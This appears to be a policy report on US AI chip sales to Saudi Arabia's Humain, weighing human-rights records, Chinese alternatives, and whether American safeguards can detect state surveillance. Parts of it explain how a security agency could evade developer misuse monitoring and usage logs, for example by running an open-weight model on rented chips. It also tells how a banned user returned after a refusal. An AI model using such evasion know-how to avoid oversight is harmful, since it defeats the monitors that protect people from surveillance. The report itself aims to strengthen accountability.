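| 2019 | 184 | Women over 21 can travel without a guardian's consent | 37 executions in one day |
| 2020 | 27 | Decree limits death sentences for child offenders | Prison sentence for al-Hathloul |
| 2021 | 65 | Al-Hathloul leaves prison | 20-year sentence for al-Sadhan's tweets |
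| 2022 | 196 | Family law written down for the first time | 81 executions in one day; 34-year sentence for al-Shehab |
| 2023 | 172 | Almadi leaves prison | Death sentence for al-Ghamdi's posts |
| 2024 | 338 to 345 | Court overturns al-Ghamdi's death sentence | 30-year sentence in its place |
| 2025 | At least 356 | Al-Shehab and dozens of others leave prison | Execution of the journalist al-Jasser |
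| 2026, to 14 November | 211 | Executions slow down | Execution over protests at age 14, according to Reprieve |

Reform and repression have gone together. Police arrested al-Hathloul and other campaigners weeks before the government lifted the ban on women driving, as they had asked. One reading is that the crown prince wants Saudis to receive new freedoms from him rather than win them by protest. If so, further economic opening could bring more social reform without making it safer to criticize the government.

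The execution totals are less useful as a measure of political repression than their size suggests. Saudi Arabia resumed executions for drug offences in November 2022 after a pause of nearly three years, which accounts for much of the later rise. ADHRB attributes about 67% of the 2025 executions to non-lethal drug cases, leaving roughly 117 for other offences. By late June 2026 the kingdom had executed 100 people that year, 65 of them for drug offences, according to Teraz.sk's *AFP* (2026). Of those 65, 43 were foreigners, and reforms for Saudi women did little for migrant workers tried without an interpreter.

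Saudi Arabia has carried out executions at a lower rate in 2026 than in 2025, although ADHRB writes of a record acceleration. There were 211 executions in the first 318 days of the year, and at that pace the total would be about 242, roughly a third fewer than in 2025. The pace has picked up since June, from about four executions a week to more than five. Executions for terrorism, the category that most often includes political defendants, fell from 40 in 2025 to 17 in 2026 as of mid-November.

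Some of those 17 cases are still among the worst on record. On 14 November 2026 the authorities executed Jawad Qureiris, aged 29. According to the London-based rights group Reprieve, cited by AFP, he had joined protests at 14 and confessed under torture. The interior ministry said that he and a second man had joined a foreign terrorist organisation and fired on security forces. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia executes five Saudis convicted of ‘terrorism-related’ offenses* (2026) reports similar ministry accusations against five men executed in October. ADHRB counts at least 18 people executed since 2015 for alleged offences as children, several of them after the 2020 decree. Human Rights Watch's *Arabie saoudite : Un homme exécuté pour des infractions commises* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has upheld another such death sentence.

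Speech prosecutions are harder to count because courts hold many hearings in secret. The releases of early 2025 helped the people freed, though many then faced travel bans. They came before the first chip announcement, so the chips can't have caused them, although Saudi officials may have released people to get a good start with Trump. Prosecutions continued, and in May 2025, the month of that announcement, a court sentenced Ahmed al-Doush, a British bank analyst, to 10 years. His family said the case concerned a deleted tweet.

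### Could Huawei supply the kingdom instead?

Huawei is the most likely Chinese replacement for Nvidia and has begun seeking large orders in the region. In August 2026 it was bidding to supply Egyptian government data centres with 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips and another 600 for running finished models, according to Al-Monitor's *China's Xi to visit Egypt for first time in decade* (2026). The US government considered supporting a rival American offer in response. The bid is evidence that Huawei thinks it can export about 2,000 chips to one customer, though it does not show that Huawei can deliver them.

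Saudi Arabia wants far more than that. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at about one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly a fifth of the rating for the Nvidia chips that Humain may buy:

2,008 ÷ 5 = about 400 Nvidia-class chips

35,000 × 5 = 175,000 Ascend chips

The Egyptian offer would therefore equal about 1% of Humain's approval. Huawei would need to export 175,000 chips to match the whole approval. The head of the US export control bureau told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. The 600,000-chip plan looks well beyond that output.

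Huawei's capacity has probably grown since. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Huawei Unveils New Chip Technologies* (2026) describes a narrowing gap with American designers. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) suggests that Chinese firms may also get more American hardware, which might have the unintended effect of leaving more Huawei Ascend chips for export.

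Surveillance needs much less hardware than Humain's commercial plans. At a fifth of the speed of American chips, about 400 of Huawei's Ascend chips could do the message-reading that would take 81 American ones, and Huawei has offered Egypt five times that many Ascends. The argument that China would supply chips if the United States refused is therefore strongest as a reply to the hope that withholding chips would prevent the surveillance of text. It is much weaker as a defence of the giant data centres, which only American companies could supply soon.

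### Whether American systems replace Chinese ones

Chinese companies were well established in Saudi Arabia before Humain existed. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecoms networks across four Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia, and that Chinese infrastructure still operates alongside the American supply. The Chinese face recognition company SenseTime, which the United States blacklisted in 2019, formed a joint venture with a PIF company in 2022. A Saudi agency that wanted Chinese surveillance software could easily find a supplier.

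Humain's Huawei promise is the clearest case of replacement. It covers only that company's equipment purchases, so it doesn't bind Saudi ministries or telecoms providers, or rule out Chinese models. In September 2026 Humain released humain-m3, an Arabic model built on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Liu (2026) reports in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, that humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters and was further trained on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic.

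TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* reports that Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. If so, Humain did more than download a free model, and MiniMax is a supplier to a Saudi state company. Aramco, now Humain's second-largest owner, was reportedly running a model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in its main data centre in 2025. Humain seems to have kept its American chips despite both choices.

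Saudi officials have been open about their interest in both US and Chinese suppliers. *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) quotes a senior official praising a "great wave" of Chinese scientific innovation. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, part of an effort to reduce China's advantage in technology. The Middle Eastern signatories named in Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) are Israel, the Emirates and Qatar.

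The remote-access rule of November 2026 could encourage American and Chinese systems to develop side by side. A Saudi operator that wants Chinese customers has a reason to serve them on Chinese machines, where the rule doesn't apply.

On present evidence, American supply has replaced Chinese hardware in Humain's data centres but supplemented Chinese technology almost everywhere else. This undermines the argument that the kingdom must choose one side. It also limits what American conditions can achieve, because a ministry turned away by an American provider could try a Chinese provider in the same country.

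### What Saudis gain from the services

The claim that ordinary Saudis benefit is the easiest to believe and the least studied. In Arab News' *AI factories will power Saudi Arabia’s next phase of digital transformation* (2026), the Nvidia executive Marc Domenech describes data centres turning into "factories" that produce intelligence at scale as organisations adopt AI. Good AI services could ease the labour shortage that the crown prince described at the White House. Saudis are also better off if they can register a company in an afternoon or ask a medical question in their own dialect.

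Many of these benefits don't require chips inside the kingdom. Saudis can already use chatbots that run in Europe, and an Arabic model works just as well from a data centre in Ireland, apart from a slight delay. Local chips matter more for the jobs and rental income they bring, and for hospitals and public bodies that must keep records in the country.

Much of the new capacity is for foreign customers. An unnamed American customer accounts for 50 MW, about 60% of the expansion that The National reported in October. Humain's AMD machines serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Saudis may still benefit from the rent these customers pay, but no published study appears to measure how much of it reaches them, or how the services have affected their health, income or education.

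### The missing comparison

Execution and sentencing totals alone would not show whether the deals had affected human rights in Saudi Arabia, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the deals. If executions fall again in 2027, supporters could credit American influence, while critics could point out that drug policy explains most of the change. If a court hands down another 30-year sentence for tweets, critics could say the deals emboldened it, and supporters could reply that such sentences began in the years of isolation.

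The Emirates and Egypt are imperfect comparisons for Saudi Arabia. The Emirates has easier access to American chips, but it also has a different ruler, far fewer people and a different history of dissent. If Egypt chose Huawei, researchers could observe how its government used the machines, but they would still have to separate the supplier's effect from those of the other differences between Egypt and Saudi Arabia. The Saudi deployment is also very new. Humain's Nvidia cloud had been on sale for only about three months by early December 2026, and a security agency would probably need longer to build anything on it.

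Individual releases are easier to trace to diplomacy than national trends are. An official who asked the Saudis to release a particular prisoner knows when he asked, what he offered and how they replied, and could eventually disclose this. Neither the US nor the Saudi government has published that kind of record for the chip talks.

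## Whether American ownership or operation can prevent misuse

Supporters of the deals also argue that the Saudi government will find it harder to misuse data centres that Americans run. Soliman's memo for the Middle East Institute describes the Gulf sites as a "secure, US government-approved environment". An American operator faces American courts, shareholders and reporters, and its contracts usually forbid customers to spy on whole populations, whereas the Saudi AI company Humain is chaired by the crown prince.

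American ownership or operation may offer some protection against misuse. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance, and Humain seems unlikely to do the same to the Saudi interior ministry. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had published the story, about three years after the unit reportedly began storing phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

"Misuse" here covers both diversion of the chips, for instance to a Chinese military contractor, and repression, meaning the Saudi government's use of them against its critics. A safeguard that works perfectly against diversion can still fail to detect repression.

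### What each safeguard can detect

Before opening an account, the provider checks who owns the customer, what it wants the machines for, and whether the names appear on sanctions lists. This check can expose a Chinese company hiding behind a Malaysian one, which is the problem that the November 2026 remote access rule addresses. The provider's compliance staff see the result, but the US government sees it only if it requires the provider to report it. Most Saudi security agencies would probably pass because the sanctions lists name few of them, though the US Treasury did sanction the crown prince's Rapid Intervention Force in 2021. An agency worried about the check could rent the machines through a contractor or a civilian ministry.

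Usage logs exist mainly so that the provider can send a bill. They record how many chips a customer used, for how long, how much data it stored and where, and which services it bought, such as transcription. They don't normally record what the data was. A company training a large model on thousands of chips stands out in these logs. A government reading text messages would not. If each of the 1.75 billion messages that Saudis might send in a day takes up 300 bytes, the agency would have to store this much:

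1.75 billion × 300 bytes = about 0.5 terabytes a day, or 190 terabytes a year

A hospital's scans can fill that much space. Logs are therefore much better at catching diversion than at catching this kind of repression.

An acceptable-use policy, the part of the contract that forbids certain uses, is one of the few safeguards aimed directly at repression. It gives the provider the right to act on abuse but does not itself detect it, so someone else must discover the abuse first.

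Misuse monitoring by a model's developer has the best chance of catching repression because it examines what users ask the model to do. Software scans the requests and passes suspicious ones to the developer's staff, who can close the account. This monitoring works only while the model runs on machines the developer can monitor, and large customers often negotiate terms under which the developer keeps little or none of their text.

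Guards, cameras and regular counts of serial numbers can reveal that somebody has removed chips from a building. The operator sees the results of these checks first, and BIS may see them through the licence's reporting conditions.

A chip location check can detect remotely whether a chip has been smuggled abroad. In one common design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 400 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Riyadh to Shenzhen, more than 6,000 kilometres away, could not answer a server in Riyadh in under 60 milliseconds. But the test can't distinguish Humain's building from a police headquarters across the city, or show who is using the chip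 remotely.

The other safeguards exist so that US companies or the government can suspend service or supply to a customer that misuses the technology. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes. A chip maker can withhold software updates, and the United States can refuse the next shipment, but chips already delivered will keep working. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

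### One agency and three data centres

Suppose a Saudi security agency has collected a year of text messages from the telephone companies and wants to find everyone who complained about the Neom evictions. It would need about 81 chips to keep up with every text message in the country, according to the earlier estimate. The table compares how the agency's search might go in three kinds of data centre.

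| Safeguard | An American company's cloud region | A Humain-owned centre rented to an American cloud firm | Humain's own chips with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Work if the agency uses its own name | Cover only the American firm's customers | In Humain's hands |
| Usage logs | The American company sees volumes, not content | The American firm sees volumes while it runs the machines | In Humain's hands |
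| Acceptable-use policy | Enforceable | Enforceable during the lease | Humain's own terms, if it applies any |
| Developer's misuse monitoring | Only if the agency uses a model the developer can monitor | Only if the agency uses a model the developer can monitor | None |
| Physical security | Run by the American company | Probably shared with Humain | Run by Humain |
| Location checks | Passed | Passed | Passed |
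| Suspension | Fast, but the agency can keep copies | Fast, but Humain keeps the chips | Limited to updates and future shipments |

The agency would face the most obstacles in the American company's region. If it sent the messages to a hosted frontier model and asked for a list of people who had criticised the government, the developer's filters might well flag the request. The agency could avoid this by running *Jais 3* on rented chips. The cloud company would then see a government customer keeping some 81 chips busy, but a ministry translating documents could look the same.

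In the rented centre, the agency could approach either the American tenant or Humain, the landlord. As a customer of the American firm, it would face much the same checks as in the American company's region, although refusing the agency would mean refusing the government that owns the firm's building. If the agency instead asked Humain for direct use of the machines, Humain would probably have to disconnect some of them from the American firm's software, and the firm would notice the missing capacity. That protection would end with the lease, after which Humain could erase the machines, install an open-weight model and serve whomever it liked.

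The only Americans with any control over the chips Humain owns are the suppliers and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Commerce Department has promised that BIS will "monitor compliance on an ongoing basis", but BIS can only monitor what the export conditions cover. If those conditions only require Humain to name its tenants, American officials could learn that an agency is using the chips and still have no breach to punish.

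A security agency may not need a data centre. In August 2026 Humain and AMD launched a ready-made system for companies that don't want to invest in very large facilities, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). The companies are marketing it to the oil, finance and manufacturing industries, and there is no public sign that a security agency has bought one. If an agency bought one and kept it in its own building, even Humain might not know how it was being used.

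### What Microsoft could see in the Israeli case

The closest precedent for an American cloud company discovering surveillance by a government customer is Microsoft's work with Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises the findings. The system reportedly recorded millions of mobile calls a day, and intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

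According to leaked Microsoft documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, though not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. Uncompressed telephone audio takes up about 29 megabytes an hour, so 11,500 terabytes could hold roughly 400 million hours of calls. That is also about 60 times the storage the hypothetical Saudi agency would need for a year of text.

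Microsoft knew who the customer was. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* cites a Guardian report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021 and allegedly promised the unit a separate area within Azure. Engineers were reportedly told not to refer to the unit by name. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit planned to store.

Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe, translate and process material from mass surveillance, as Fortune recounts. For its first investigation, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. In a public statement that May, Microsoft (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it cannot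 see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review, which led to the cut-off. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff on 25 September, company president Smith (2025) announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He said the investigators had worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account.

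Nobody at Microsoft opened the customer's files. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft could see the customer, the location, the amount of storage and the kinds of service, but it didn't check whether the files were phone calls or whose calls they were. This was at least partly a choice, because a provider that holds the encryption keys can usually open a customer's files. But customers would have good reason to leave a provider that did so whenever it became suspicious.

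The cut-off may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after its first article, and sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN the decision had not impaired the military's operations. The official had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the unit would have lost little if it had already copied its files elsewhere.

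### How Saudi Arabia lost and regained Pegasus

Saudi Arabia has lost access to foreign surveillance technology and then regained it. NSO Group needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry to export its Pegasus spyware. It installed Pegasus for Saudi Arabia in 2017 for $55 million, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom’s NSO spyware license*.

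NSO reportedly cancelled its Saudi contract after Khashoggi's killing and resumed work the following year. *Israel: Surveillance technology companies allegedly aided Saudi spying* (Bergman and Mazzetti, 2021) reported that the Israeli government had secretly authorised several surveillance companies to work for Saudi Arabia even after the killing.

The Saudi licence later expired, and Israel's defence ministry declined to renew it because of the kingdom's abuse of the spyware. Without it, NSO could no longer do routine maintenance, and the Saudi systems began to crash. Calls between the crown prince's aides, NSO executives and Israeli officials failed to settle the matter. Before the Abraham Accords of 2020, in which the Emirates and Bahrain established relations with Israel, the crown prince telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister. Netanyahu wanted Saudi Arabia to let Israeli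 airliners cross its airspace, and he ordered the ministry to fix the problem.

An official called NSO's operations room that night. The compliance officer on duty refused to reconnect the Saudis without a signed licence, then accepted an email from the ministry, and Pegasus was soon running again. A courier brought the stamped permit the next morning.

Netanyahu's office called it "a complete lie" that he had offered foreign leaders such systems in return for a political achievement. This denies the bargain but doesn't directly deny that he had the licence renewed. There may have been a further suspension. WBGO (2021), an American public radio station, carried a report that NSO had blocked five government agencies over misuse and that the Washington Post had named Saudi Arabia among the suspended clients. The report doesn't date the Saudi suspension.

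If the Times account is right, withholding maintenance gave Israel leverage, since the crown prince made the call himself. But the Israeli government wanted something else from him and gave up that leverage within an evening. US officials could face the same temptation, because the United States wants Saudi investment. Their threat would also be weaker, because spyware needs constant repair as Apple and Google fix the flaws it relies on, whereas a chip running a downloaded model can sort messages for years without its maker's help.

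### Surveillance accounts that OpenAI banned

AI developers have caught some users working on state surveillance. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user, possibly connecting from China, who wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used the tool. According to Engadget, another banned account was used to draft a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" to help track the movements of Uyghurs.

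In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, as Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned and had it polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools. In June OpenAI banned another group that had wanted help designing social media monitoring systems and writing propaganda, according to its *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

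OpenAI learned about these projects because it could read the requests, whereas Microsoft did not read Unit 8200's files. But the users OpenAI banned in 2025 typically wanted help designing or advertising their tools, and did not run the monitoring through ChatGPT. VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* reports that the people behind the smear campaign did their monitoring with local copies of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. If so, OpenAI might never have noticed a more careful group that also wrote its reports on a local model.

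None of these cases involves Saudi Arabia. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the people it banned weren't supposed to have accounts. A developer with a national contract in Saudi Arabia, as xAI plans to have, would have to ban an agency of the government that was paying it.

### Secrecy, money and local staff

An American operator that wanted to stop the hypothetical agency would face problems that better software can't solve, some of which come from secrecy. The conditions on Humain's licence are unpublished, so an employee or journalist who discovered the agency on Humain's machines couldn't tell whether Humain had broken any of them. Customers' names are often confidential too. For example, The National reported that an American company was taking 50 MW of Humain's capacity, but the company's name is confidential.

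Privacy technologies such as customer-held keys and encrypted memory protect a European company's archive from the Saudi police, but they can also prevent an American company from seeing what is in a Saudi police archive it stores.

A US firm that restricts a customer's use of its services may also lose business. The Israeli defence ministry has since moved much of its computing to Amazon and Google and wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale, according to The Decoder, which cites the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Microsoft could absorb the loss, but a cloud firm in Saudi Arabia whose building, electricity and largest customers all depend on the state would be risking far more.

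The location of the data probably mattered in the Israeli case too, because holding it in Europe exposed Microsoft to possible legal trouble there. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres inside Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, partly to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. The cloud regions in Saudi Arabia likewise keep data inside the country, so a company there would face less outside legal pressure to act.

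Local employees may also know things that headquarters doesn't. The head of Microsoft Israel left in 2026 after an internal investigation into the unit's work with the ministry, and Microsoft France took over its management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The investigators reportedly asked whether the local office had been open with headquarters and whether some employees felt divided loyalties. Microsoft's closing account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, doesn't mention the departures, but it promises a closer look at how the company handles government security clearances in some countries. An employee with such a clearance may learn exactly what a security agency is doing but have no legal right to tell a manager abroad, and in Saudi Arabia could go to prison for doing so.

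### Is some control better than none?

Supporters can accept all of this and still prefer an American operator, mainly because abuses are then more likely to become public. The Israeli system was uncovered by people who leaked documents and talked to reporters, not by Microsoft's technical safeguards, and employees and shareholders then put pressure on the company. A large American firm has thousands of staff outside Saudi Arabia who can do this fairly safely, while Humain's employees mostly can't.

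That seems right about an American company's own cloud, though the benefit may be small. If the hypothetical agency lost its account, it could copy a year of text messages over a 10-gigabit connection in less than two days:

190 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits a second = about 42 hours

It would then need about 81 chips elsewhere. Moving 11,500 terabytes the same way would take more than three months, so a cut-off does more damage to a system that stores audio, unless the agency already has a copy.

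The argument also assumes that the agency would choose to rent from Americans. An agency that feared exposure would have little reason to do so when Humain's machines were available in the same city. American safeguards would then keep American services out of the surveillance, and might deny the agency the best models and the engineers who support them, but they wouldn't prevent the surveillance. They also aren't a reason to approve chips for Humain, because Amazon's contract terms don't apply to machines that Humain owns and runs.

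### Making the controls verifiable

Several people and groups have proposed ways to let outsiders check these controls, mostly to address other problems. Soliman's proposal to publish the Commerce Department's requirements covers physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, but not surveillance. If the published requirements did not limit Saudi agencies, BIS could add a limit modelled on its rule for Chinese tenants.

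The proposals for audits come mainly from rights groups. After Microsoft's cut-off, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and five others asked the company to publish its full findings, including which government bodies and services the review covered. According to EFF, the same law firm had conducted an earlier review that found nothing, so the groups also asked what would make the new one thorough. In May 2026 Access Now complained that Microsoft had finished the review without releasing the promised findings. Microsoft has since published a summary of a few pages, in which it announces stricter checks before national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The summary doesn't name the military unit or describe the stored data.

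The groups were writing about Israel, but an audit in Saudi Arabia would need the same things. The auditor would have to see the tenant list and usage logs, visit without notice, and interview staff outside the kingdom. Someone other than Humain would have to choose the auditor and publish the results.

Even a powerful auditor can approve a system it hasn't been able to verify. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that US government reviewers spent years trying to learn how a major Microsoft cloud product protected sensitive data as it moved between servers. Microsoft never fully explained it, and the reviewers couldn't vouch for the product's security, but the government approved it anyway. If the US government can't get full answers about a service it buys for its own agencies, it may struggle to get them from a Saudi state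 company.

Nobody seems to have proposed a public list of events that would automatically suspend Saudi Arabia's chip supply. Senators Welch and Wyden came close in 2024 by asking Congress's auditor when an agency might revoke a licence. The six rights groups asked Microsoft what further steps it would take to suspend business with government bodies where there is evidence of grave abuses. Microsoft has promised to review its policies after "intervening events", but it will decide which events count.

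The Pegasus case is a good argument for naming in advance the events that would stop shipments. Israeli officials had refused to renew a licence because of abuse, the prime minister reportedly overruled them in private, and the public found out more than a year later. For Humain's chips, a useful trigger would be an event outsiders can observe without the company's help, such as a court ruling that a Saudi agency used the machines against a critic, or Humain's refusal to admit an inspector. The licence could then stop the next shipment until BIS published its reasons for resuming, so a president could still choose to send the chips but would have to do it openly.
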